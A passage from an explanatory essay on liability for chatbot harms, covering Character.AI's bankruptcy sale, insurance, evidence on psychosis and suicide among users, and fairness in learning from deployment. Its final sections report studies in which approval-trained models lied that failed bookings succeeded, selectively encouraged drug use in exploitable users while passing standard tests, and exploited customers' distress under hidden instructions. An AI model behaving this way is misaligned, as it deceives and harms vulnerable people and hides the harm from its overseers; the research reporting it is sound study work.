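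Claimants usually can't pursue the buyer either. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposes to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". Such terms make sense because a buyer who inherited unlimited claims would pay less or not buy at all, and every creditor would lose. But these assets include AI models, and the company discloses that it trains models on users' conversations. The buyer would therefore acquire what the company learned from its users without most of the responsibility for the people it harmed.

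The conversations are also up for sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) describes an objection by 42 attorneys general, who said the sale covered chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data included risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged. Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026) reported that the opening bidder had been formed a day before its $10 million bid, which placed no privacy limits on the buyer. Character.AI now says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18, and will transfer adults' data only so that they can keep using the service.

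Even so, Jones objects that deleting a child's chats does not remove what a model learned from them, and that nobody has established whether Setzer's conversations helped train the models for sale. The states want the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data from the sale. They cite cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data, including one in 2022 that involved children under 13. Such an order would take away the benefit of wrongful learning, but it would also leave less money for injured people, since the models are among the company's few valuable assets.

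States may struggle to collect money themselves. After the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, California sued it in state court over a data breach. Paul, Weiss' *Restructuring Debt Capital Solutions Group Bulletin August 2026* (2026) reports that the bankruptcy court made California drop its claims for money because the court had already confirmed a plan for the company's debts.

Bankruptcy also weakens the incentive to take care, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company worth $45 million faces a 10% chance of $500 million in injury claims, and could remove the danger for $10 million. The precaution would prevent $50 million of expected harm. But the owners can lose only the $45 million, so the precaution is worth just $4.5 million to them, and they will skip it. A start-up already running out of cash has even less to lose. Liability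 is therefore likely to be a stronger incentive for OpenAI or Google than for a small company with a dangerous product.

### Insurance and punitive damages

To deal with insolvency, defenders of liability would require companies to carry insurance, as most American states require of drivers. Injured people could then claim on the policy even if the company had collapsed. In the invented example, damages for every case under the updated version would come to about $5.50 a year per user, plus the insurer's costs and profit. Defenders would say that a company unable to pay that much should not be operating, because its product does more damage than it can pay for.

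An insurer would also have its own reasons to demand precautions. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that insurers can encourage safer AI through the prices they charge, the standards they set and the risks they refuse to cover. It cites cyber insurers, which charge lower premiums to companies with good security and turn away some with poor security. If premiums did not reflect a company's conduct, insurance would discourage precautions, because the company would no longer bear the cost of its own carelessness.

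But Tomei and colleagues also list obstacles. Insurers can't easily inspect the inner workings of an AI model, and courts have not settled who is liable for what. Many products also depend on the same few underlying models, so one fault could produce many claims at once, whereas car accidents mostly happen independently. An insurer might also find it simplest to make companies turn away anyone who seems vulnerable, including people with nowhere else to go.

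For harms that rarely reach court, defenders propose punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish and deter. If only one victim in ten wins, a company pays for a tenth of the harm it causes, and multiplying each award by ten would make it pay for all of it. But the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, so they usually can't make up the difference where fewer than about one victim in ten wins. California also requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so a company that was merely careless would not have to pay them.

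Punitive damages also work poorly with compulsory insurance. California does not let companies insure against them, so if a company were insolvent, its policy would pay victims only their compensation. Someone must also set a minimum level of cover that is high enough to pay victims but not so high that only the largest companies can afford to release anything. That requires estimating the harm a new product might do before anyone has used it, which relying on the courts was supposed to make unnecessary.

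## Whether the harms are concentrated and whether chatbots cause them

All four views depend partly on who suffers serious harm and on whether chatbots cause it. Critics who say chatbots harm vulnerable people make three separate claims: that vulnerable people use chatbots, that chatbots respond worse to them than to other people, and that the conversations leave them worse off.

Each claim can be true without the next. Many people in despair phone crisis lines, for example, but that doesn't show that crisis lines cause despair. A chatbot may also give a delusional user a terrible answer that does no harm because he ignores it.

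### Vulnerable people among the users

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and a similar share seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. These groups overlap. OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. The estimates therefore imply about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

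*AI in Psychotherapy* applies the same percentages to a more recent figure of 900 million weekly users and gets 630,000 and 1.3 million. These numbers are higher only because ChatGPT had more users, since nobody had measured the percentages again.

OpenAI calls these estimates initial and warns that they may change materially. Its software misses some people in danger and flags others who are well, and small errors can change the estimates a great deal when the condition is rare. The software also analyzes only what people type, so it would miss a suicidal user who asks ChatGPT only about unrelated topics. Outsiders cannot check the figures. Raicu cites a warning from Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

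It is hard to say whether these rates are high. In the US government's annual survey on drug use and health, roughly 1.4% of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them spent five or six weeks planning and told ChatGPT about it, about 0.15% would do so in a typical week, which matches OpenAI's estimate. But nobody knows how long people spend planning or how many of them mention it to a chatbot, so ChatGPT's users could be more suicidal than other people, less so, or about the same.

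The comparison is no easier for psychosis. According to the World Health Organization, schizophrenia affects about one person in 300 worldwide, more than four times OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania together. But most people with schizophrenia are not in an acute episode in any given week, and other illnesses also cause psychosis.

Young people may be overrepresented among those who ask chatbots for help with personal problems. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites research by RAND, an American policy institute, in which 22% of people aged 18 to 21 used generative AI for mental health advice. Psychosis most often begins at about that age. *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, a chatbot used for friendship or romance.

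A company therefore cannot treat a user in crisis as unforeseeable. Even if OpenAI's estimates were ten times too high, more than 100,000 ChatGPT users a week would still show signs of planning suicide.

### Worse answers for people in more danger

Kempermann and colleagues graded the same health and financial advice for different people and found that it can be more dangerous to vulnerable people. Other researchers have tested whether these people also get worse answers.

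Sharma and colleagues drew their 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A language model graded each conversation for the user's vulnerability and for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, such as by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often a conversation had moderate or severe potential to distort and showed signs that the user had actually been misled. Signs of false beliefs, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, appeared in about one conversation in 2,000. The researchers regard that rate as a minimum because people rarely return to a conversation to report that it misled them.

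The risk also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential to distort, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all use, so an average over all Claude conversations is weighted heavily toward coding.

These results show where the danger is concentrated, but not that Claude treats vulnerable people worse than it would treat anyone else who said the same things. Vulnerable users bring up riskier subjects, and in the most common pattern of distorted belief, users sought Claude's agreement and built on it. A single model also rated both vulnerability and distortion from the same text, so a dramatic conversation could score highly on both.

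In an experiment summarised in Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026), Elaine Shen and colleagues wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might send, and paired each with a message of similar length and style but no psychotic content. They sent every message to three versions of ChatGPT, and clinicians rated the answers without knowing which version had produced them.

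The odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for the psychotic messages as for the ordinary ones on the free version, and nine times as high on the paid version of GPT-5. *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) gives lower figures from the same study, about 26 and eight. The chatbot's failure rate rises by a smaller factor than the odds do. If 5% of ordinary messages received a poor answer, for instance, odds 43 times as high would mean that about 69% of psychotic messages did, which is about 14 times the rate.

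The safety gap between ChatGPT's free and paid versions matters for fairness. Only about 50 million of its 900 million users pay, and people at risk of psychosis are more likely than others to be poor, so those in most danger may be using the less safe free version.

Part of the difference reflects the difficulty of the task, because an ordinary message is easier to answer well than a paranoid one. The clinicians could also see which messages were psychotic. The researchers ran the test on 28 and 29 August 2025, according to their dataset, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*. That was about five weeks before OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. But the experiment used single messages, and one of the researchers, Amandeep Jutla, told Dolan that chatbots tend to do worse in long conversations.

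### Simulated patients

Researchers can study longer conversations without endangering anyone by having one AI model play the patient. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) created 30 simulated patients by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want. One patient was manic and wanted help with a risky plan. Each patient had three conversations of up to ten exchanges with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Another model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

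The chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and their behaviour deteriorated as conversations went on. The researchers also ran conversations in which a psychologically healthy adult wanted the same six things, and scores were significantly lower. This comparison is better evidence than one with ordinary messages, because the healthy user was also asking for things like agreement or reassurance.

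The team then took 482 conversations that had gone wrong and replaced the chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one. The chatbot's next reply was also safer, and some of the improvement lasted for at least five exchanges. A chatbot's earlier replies, and not only the user's state of mind, therefore help push a conversation in a dangerous direction.

The chatbots' scores differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 out of 10, close to the lowest possible score, while GPT-5 came next with 3.02 and Grok 4 did worst. When the researchers repeated the test of Claude with an OpenAI model as both patient and judge, its score rose to 1.9 but was still the lowest. A chatbot can therefore be built without a large gap between vulnerable and healthy users, which weakens a company's argument that the people it endangers are simply hard to serve.

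In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested people's access to help when they are in most danger. They simulated six people, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, both when thinking about suicide and when explicitly planning it. Between May and July 2026, the simulated users had 960 conversations of 20 exchanges each with the versions of the products available to the public. A language model counted harmful behaviours, such as agreeing with hopeless beliefs or standing in for professional care.

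| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours | Average number when the user was thinking about suicide | Average number when the user was planning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% | 12.2 | 17.9 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% | 10.6 | 21.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 8.9 | 15.1 |
| Replika, a companion app | 76.7% | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 3.0 | 1.3 |

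Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with five or more harmful behaviours in 10% of conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was in between, with 35.8%. GPT-5.5 became safer as the danger rose, whereas the companion apps and Grok became more harmful. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations but still behaved badly in most of them, so a company cannot assume that a chatbot that recognises a crisis will respond well.

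Liao and colleagues did not simulate any users who were well, so their test cannot show how much worse these products treat people in crisis than other people. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but a single OpenAI model did the grading, and it may have been more sensitive to explicit talk of suicide.

Simulated patients can show what a chatbot is capable of saying, but generally not how often it says it to real people. Weilnhammer and colleagues told their simulated users to try to provoke failures, and they tested the underlying models without the safeguards that a finished product may add. Clinicians found most of the exchanges they read plausible. Their ratings agreed only moderately with the automated scores (a correlation of 0.49), but the clinicians agreed even less with each other (0.41).

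A chatbot can show few harmful behaviours without helping the user. One that refused to talk about suicide at all might score well. Cha and colleagues showed examples of chatbot answers to 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners who work with young people, and interviewed them. The practitioners said that an answer can look appropriate and still do harm, and that chatbots should lead young people towards human help. A teenager who has found the courage to ask for help may not ask again after being refused.

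### What happens to people who use chatbots

The best-known experiment on people is a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. The trial shows that a company can choose to follow the rules of medical research. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that an ethics board approved it, and that participants gave explicit consent and received $100.

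People who talked about personal topics ended the trial slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. People who used either voice were slightly less lonely than those who used text. The researchers adjusted for the time each person spent with ChatGPT, and the voices led people to spend longer, so even these comparisons don't rest purely on random assignment.

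News reports about chatbots and loneliness often rely on a different result. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and then turned to ChatGPT for company. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

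The study was also far too small to detect rare, serious harm. If the participants resembled ChatGPT's users in general, one or two of the 981 would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and perhaps one would show signs of psychosis or mania. The average participant spent just over five minutes a day with the chatbot, whereas people who say a chatbot drew them into a delusion often describe talking to it for hours.

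Trials that compare chatbots with an alternative have found both benefits and disappointing results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial in which students given a wellness app called Flourish gained a stronger sense of belonging, while students without it changed little. The effects did not differ significantly between students who began with better mental health and those who began with worse. However, Flourish is built to improve wellbeing, and a trial of students provides little evidence about people in an acute crisis.

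In another experiment, texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned person did, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have contributed to the difference. The same paper cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said it had helped stop them from taking their own lives. Users may be mistaken about the cause whether they credit a chatbot with helping them or blame it for their breakdown, so researchers who count one kind of report should also count the other.

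Surveys that follow people for longer suggest that heavy use of AI companions goes with slightly lower wellbeing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots intensively at first tended to keep doing so, and people who used them intensively at follow-up spent less time with others in person and reported lower wellbeing. This indirect link between early use and later wellbeing was weak, with initial use one standard deviation above average predicting wellbeing only 0.03 standard deviations lower. Early use had no significant direct link to later wellbeing.

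The researchers suspect that chatbots displace human company, but they measured people's chatbot use, social life and wellbeing at the same follow-up, so they cannot tell which changed first. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not take part in the second survey, and those who had fared worst may have been the least likely to reply.

A weak average link would also appear if a companion app did little to most users and seriously harmed a few. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, looked at vulnerable users separately and found lower and more volatile moods in nearly 44% of them, both during and after use. Mildly distressed users tended to feel better on the day they used a companion and worse afterwards. Companions may relieve distress briefly and then deepen it, or people may turn to them at the start of a bad week. In a study summarised by *Disrupted Companionship*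 (2026), Yuan and colleagues used a comparison designed to approximate an experiment and found that several signs of distress increased in companion users' social media posts. This gives some support to the idea that companions deepen distress, although people who take up a companion may differ from others in ways the comparison misses.

### Psychiatric records

Doctors' notes cover the severe cases that trials miss. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, by Zachary Bergson and colleagues, searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for mentions of AI. Among 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, the researchers identified 28 (0.013%) whose psychosis involved chatbot use. They found another 28 with delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

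*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News Alert, 2026) reports that in 64% of the cases that involved a chatbot, it had worsened existing symptoms, and that it had rarely set off new ones. This partly supports the companies' reply that chatbots reach people who are already in danger, but worsening an existing illness is still a harm.

The records also suggest that, among patients with psychosis, the harm is concentrated in those having their first episode. Of the patients whose psychosis involved a chatbot, 61% were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. One of the researchers, Julia Sheffield, told Psychiatric News Alert that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Most people at this stage have no diagnosis yet, so a company could not protect them by asking new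 users about their medical history. But each group had only 28 people, so the true difference could be much larger or smaller.

Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That period covers about 57% of the time studied, so an even spread would have put 16 cases there. GPT-4o's tendency to agree excessively may explain the difference, but by then far more people were using chatbots, and doctors had begun to ask about them. The researchers say their study design cannot establish the cause.

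The Vanderbilt team's rate of 0.013% is hardly comparable with OpenAI's estimates, although the team also writes that they converge. OpenAI counted users with signs of psychosis or mania in a single week, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to those signs, while the Vanderbilt team counted patients over more than three years whose doctors had noticed and recorded a link.

A Danish study had similar findings. According to PsyPost, the team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 181 notes about chatbots, concerning 126 people. Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of these patients, most often by worsening their delusions. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbots may have helped others, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg", because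 doctors record only some of what their patients do. He acknowledges that the study does not prove that chatbots caused the harm, but thinks there is enough evidence to advise people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious.

That seems a sensible conclusion for a doctor, because a patient loses little by being careful, but a court or regulator needs more evidence. Doctors' notes show that severe cases exist and roughly who suffers them. They cannot provide a reliable rate, because doctors miss many cases and mostly write about chatbots when something has gone wrong. They also cannot show how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, likewise concludes that the case reports can suggest explanations but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

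### A study that could settle it

Chat logs would help establish the order of events. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford plan to compare patients' conversations with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. If a delusion grows each time a chatbot endorses it, and the patient's sleep and treatment deteriorate afterwards, the chatbot becomes a more likely cause. But a study of patients alone would leave out people who had similar conversations and never became ill.

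A randomised trial would deal with this problem, but it would have to be very large. Suppose a version of a chatbot doubles the yearly risk of serious harm in a vulnerable group from 100 to 200 per 100,000, as in the invented example. By usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 23,500 group members using each version for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the group makes up 0.15% of users, researchers would have to screen about 31 million people to find the 47,000 they need. The largest AI companies could do that, but no university could.

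No ethics board should let a company give people in crisis a version that it expects to be worse. But a company that believes it has a safer version could introduce it gradually, in random order, and compare outcomes for people who already have it with outcomes for those still waiting. With the same invented rates, a one-month comparison would need about 12 times as many people, or 564,000. That is fewer than half of the 1.2 million people who OpenAI estimates show signs of suicidal planning in a week. The company would need help from health services to learn about deaths and hospital admissions, with strict protection for users' privacy. People who waited longest would spend a few more weeks with the older version, so the delay would need a limit and an independent board able to end it early.

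Such a trial would show whether one version is more dangerous than another, which is what someone deciding on an update needs to know. Finding out whether vulnerable people are better off with a chatbot than without one would take a different trial. Researchers could randomly choose some of the people on a waiting list for therapy, offer them a chatbot, and compare them with the rest. A chatbot could be better than nothing and still be more dangerous than it needs to be.

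### Bystanders and the images made with Grok

All of this research concerns people who talk to chatbots. In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real women and children. Many of the victims were involved only because someone could find a photograph of them online.

The image is itself an injury, whatever the victim's medical history, so the hardest question about chatbots and psychosis, whether the victim would have become ill anyway, barely arises here. The users who asked xAI's tool for the images were to blame, but a company can also be responsible for making the abuse quicker and easier with a tool that produces such images on request.

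A rate of harm per user would miss these victims, and the users who requested the images may have been satisfied with them. Commercial pressure did not clearly discourage the harm. Liao and colleagues report that Grok reached 17.8% of the American chatbot market that month, citing a Reuters article with a headline about Grok gaining market share amid the backlash.

People also learned little new from the episode. Software had been used to make fake sexual images of women for years before xAI released an image generator, so the company did not need a public release to discover that some users would try this.

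## Whether the learning process itself pushes harm onto a minority

The way a company learns from deployment can affect who gets hurt, even if nobody intends it to. An experiment that minimizes total harm may put most of that harm on people with poor alternatives. A chatbot that learns from users' approval may learn to give harmful answers to the few users who approve of them.

### The cheapest people to experiment on

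In a bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with different, unknown average payouts. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine. Trying every machine reveals which one pays best, but each turn on a poor machine costs money. Doctors choosing between drugs and companies choosing between versions of a product face the same problem. Regret is what people lose by receiving a worse option while the system learns which one is best.

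*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) studies how this burden falls on different groups. In its simplest example, members of group A can receive option 1 or 2, and members of group B can receive option 1 or 3. Option 1 is the worse choice for both groups, but nobody knows that at the start.

Suppose the three options are worth 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 to each person who receives them, and that it takes 1,000 trials of option 1 to establish that it is worse than option 2. A member of A loses 0.1 per trial by missing out on option 2, while a member of B loses 0.4. If all the trials are run on A, the total loss is 100, all borne by A. If they are split evenly, the total loss is 250, of which B bears 200. The total loss is therefore smallest when the trials are run on the people with the worst alternatives, because they lose the least from each trial.

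Baek and Farias prove that this happens in their basic model whenever one group's best option is worse than every other group's. In the long run, any method that minimises total regret leaves that group with as much regret as if it had experimented alone. The group therefore gains nothing from sharing information, while better-off groups can learn from its trials without adding to their own regret.

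A standard algorithm produces this outcome without any information about who is disadvantaged. It scores each option by its average result plus an allowance for uncertainty, then picks the option with the highest score. The allowance shrinks each time someone tries the option and grows slowly while nobody does. Whenever option 1's score rises above 0.6, the next member of A receives it, and the score drops again. The score therefore rarely reaches 0.9, the level at which a member of B would receive option 1.

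Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, found a similar advantage for people who can watch others experiment. The total regret of someone who experiments alone keeps growing, though ever more slowly, while an observer can keep their total below a fixed limit however long they keep choosing. Sometimes the observer needs to see only which options the other person picks, much as a tourist can follow local people to a good restaurant. People who start using a chatbot after its makers have corrected the early versions are in a similar position.

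The theorem supports only a limited complaint about fairness. Group A need not be a minority, because the burden falls on the group with poor alternatives, whatever its size. B's presence also doesn't make A worse off. A's complaint is that its work benefits B and it gets nothing in return.

### A fairer division

Baek and Farias take their remedy from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. It compares the harm each group bears with the harm it would have borne alone, then chooses the division that maximizes the product of the groups' reductions in harm. If any group gets no reduction, the product is zero, so this rule excludes testing only on A. Nash showed that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, which include treating identical groups identically and leaving no way to help one group without hurting another.

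To apply the rule to the example, we need to know how much harm B would bear if it learned alone. The number of trials needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of that difference. B's gap of 0.4 is four times A's, so B would need only a sixteenth as many trials, or about 63.

| How the groups test option 1 | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group experiments alone | 100 | 25 | 125 |
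| Only A tests it | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Even split of 1,000 trials | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Nash's rule: about 969 trials on A and 31 on B | about 97 | about 12.5 | about 109 |

An even split would give B eight times the loss it would bear alone, so B would do better to refuse. Nash's rule raises the total loss only about 9% above the lowest possible, but A still bears almost nine-tenths of it because the rule starts from the groups' unequal alternatives. Baek and Farias accept that unequal access to good options may itself be unfair, but they treat it as a separate problem because it would remain even if nobody had anything left to learn. Unequal access may be the larger problem for someone who relies on a chatbot because they cannot afford a therapist.

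Cooperation saves the two groups 25 in total if only A does the testing, and about 16 under Nash's rule, so choosing the fairer rule loses 37.5% of the saving. Baek and Farias prove that this loss is at most half when each option is open either to every group or to just one, as in the example. It can be larger in other cases. Across randomly generated problems with 50 groups, the typical loss was 1.5% when access to options was random, but 52% under a pattern chosen to make the loss large.

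Baek and Farias also applied the method to records of 5,700 patients who had taken warfarin, a blood thinner whose ideal dose can differ tenfold between patients. They calculated who would bear the burden if an algorithm had to learn the right doses by trial and error. The method with the smallest total burden put 90% of it on one of three racial groups, which the paper labels C. Nash's rule more than tripled that group's gain over learning alone, from 7.6 to 24.6, while the total gain across all three groups fell by only 0.8%. Most of the improvement came at the expense of another group, whose gain fell from 69.2 to 49.4. When Baek and Farias divided patients by age instead, fairness reduced the total gain by about 6%. Nobody received a dose this way, and the calculation assumes that a simple model describes patients correctly, but it suggests that the worst-off group can gain a lot with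 little reduction in the total.

Experiments that adapt as results arrive can also spare people harm. Chien, Deliu and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials*, describe a trial of the drug zidovudine, which assigned about half of a group of pregnant women with HIV to a placebo throughout. Tests found HIV in 52 newborns in the placebo group and 16 in the drug group. Later researchers calculated that a trial that gradually moved women to the more successful treatment could have saved 11 newborns with little loss of efficiency. But people who join such a trial early are less likely to receive the better treatment than people who join late.

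### What changes when the product is a chatbot

An ordinary A/B test assigns users at random, and a full launch gives everyone the new version. Unlike the algorithm in Baek and Farias's example, neither method singles out people with poor alternatives. Their model would fit better if a company tried risky versions on free users first because paying customers might cancel, or if it let software decide which users to experiment on.

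The model also assumes that option 1 is equally good for everyone who receives it, so trials on A provide evidence about B. The invented update violates this assumption because it helps most users but harms the vulnerable group, G. Testing it on other people would therefore show little about its effect on G.

If the algorithm counted serious harm as regret, it might protect members of G during the experiment. They have more to lose from a dangerous version than anyone else, so experimenting on people outside the group would add less regret. But the company might then launch the product without knowing how it affects vulnerable people.

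But companies mostly measure ratings and continued use. Someone with nowhere else to turn may keep using a bad chatbot, which would look like satisfaction. An algorithm that minimised lost customers could therefore send the worst versions to such people, for the same reason that it tests option 1 on A. This would repeat the old injustice of choosing research subjects because they are easy to reach, even though nobody had decided to do so.

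Baek and Farias's theorem also describes averages over a very long series of trials. Chatbot versions change every few months, and a person who dies cannot benefit when the algorithm improves. The theorem is therefore a reason to check who is harmed by an experiment, but it does not show that chatbot companies are shifting that harm onto vulnerable people.

### How approval can reward targeted harm

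Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the scores depend on users' approval, the model can improve its score by giving better advice or by telling people what they want to hear.

A large majority of sensible users can outvote a few who reward harmful answers only if the model can't tell the two groups apart. Suppose that 98% of users approve of honest answers 80% of the time and of flattery 40% of the time, while the other 2% approve of honest answers 30% of the time and of flattery 90% of the time. A model that is honest with everyone gets an average approval rate of 79%, and one that flatters everyone gets 41%. A model that flatters only the 2% and is honest with everyone else gets 80.2%, which a company watching the average would see as a small improvement.

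*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Other language models simulated the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the positive and negative ratings and repeated the process with the updated model. The four settings were therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions.

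When every simulated user gave exploitable ratings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, the booking assistant learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, because the users could not see the errors and disliked hearing about them.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users exploitable. The model received a short description of each user that hinted at whether they were easily led or independent. It learned to encourage the 2% in harmful behaviour, such as drug use, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result did not depend on describing the exploitable users as gullible. The trained model scored about the same as before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, because those tests did not include the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

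Attempts to prevent the problem had limited success. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

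Training on approval also made larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behave worse. But all of these models are now old, and the researchers designed the exploitable users to reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows that a model trained on approval can learn to find and exploit a small group of users if such a group exists and the model can recognise it. It doesn't measure how many real users are like this. Some probably are, since Sharma and colleagues found that real users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations that could distort their beliefs or actions.

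### Evidence from later models and real products

Meta has tried approval training on a real chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that Meta AI users can attach to a reply. Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart, and the hearts clustered in uses such as bonding with the AI and personal writing. A small, self-selected share of conversations therefore shaped the chatbot's tone for everyone.

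In a live test, the most heavily trained version earned 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16% and its safety score also fell. It also began saying goodbye when users didn't want to leave, because farewells had often earned hearts. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, which may attract lonely people. The researchers did not measure users' wellbeing or compare vulnerable users with others, so the increase might reflect comfort, flattery or both. In one of their examples, the reply with the higher predicted approval offered an unhappy user sources of support, so approval and safety do not always conflict.

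*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a Pinterest study, gives a clearer example of an average hiding a loss in one group. Pinterest changed its recommendations to treat a very brief look at an image as a bad sign. Overall results improved, but over time less active users were engaging less and becoming less likely to return. The loss was commercial, and Pinterest found it only by measuring for longer and looking at different kinds of user separately.

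Other work from Meta weakens the idea that people generally reward flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large datasets in which people chose between two chatbot answers. People chose the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The gap was often largest when the user was right. In one dataset, however, it reached 23.4 points for mistaken moral claims. A few people in crisis could also strongly prefer agreement even if the preference across all raters is weak.

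The same researchers found that current models respond to the kind of cue that made targeting possible in Williams and colleagues' experiment. They gave 14 models messages, written as if by fictional users, that invited undeserved agreement. Placing a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but with only 14% from those who seemed most open to it. Someone with a fixed delusion is likely to seem closed to disagreement and may need it more.

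Models can also exploit weaknesses that users disclose. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's customer assistant, with a hidden instruction to promote the option they would not normally recommend. Twelve used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. One told an airline customer to take a $150 voucher because money was tight, although a $420 refund was available. An instruction caused this behaviour, so the study is not evidence about approval training. One model, GPT-6.1 Sol, promoted the assigned option in at most 2.1% of its replies, so companies can build models that largely resist such instructions.

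One proposed fix, described in *RLHS* (2025), is to have people rate an answer after seeing its simulated consequences. In a study with human participants, people were more satisfied in hindsight with a model trained this way than with one trained on immediate ratings. However, *MONA* (2025) warns that feedback based on later outcomes can reward a model for manipulating events over several steps. Hindsight also helps less with the most serious harms, because someone may remain deluded for months and still approve of the chatbot that encouraged the delusion.

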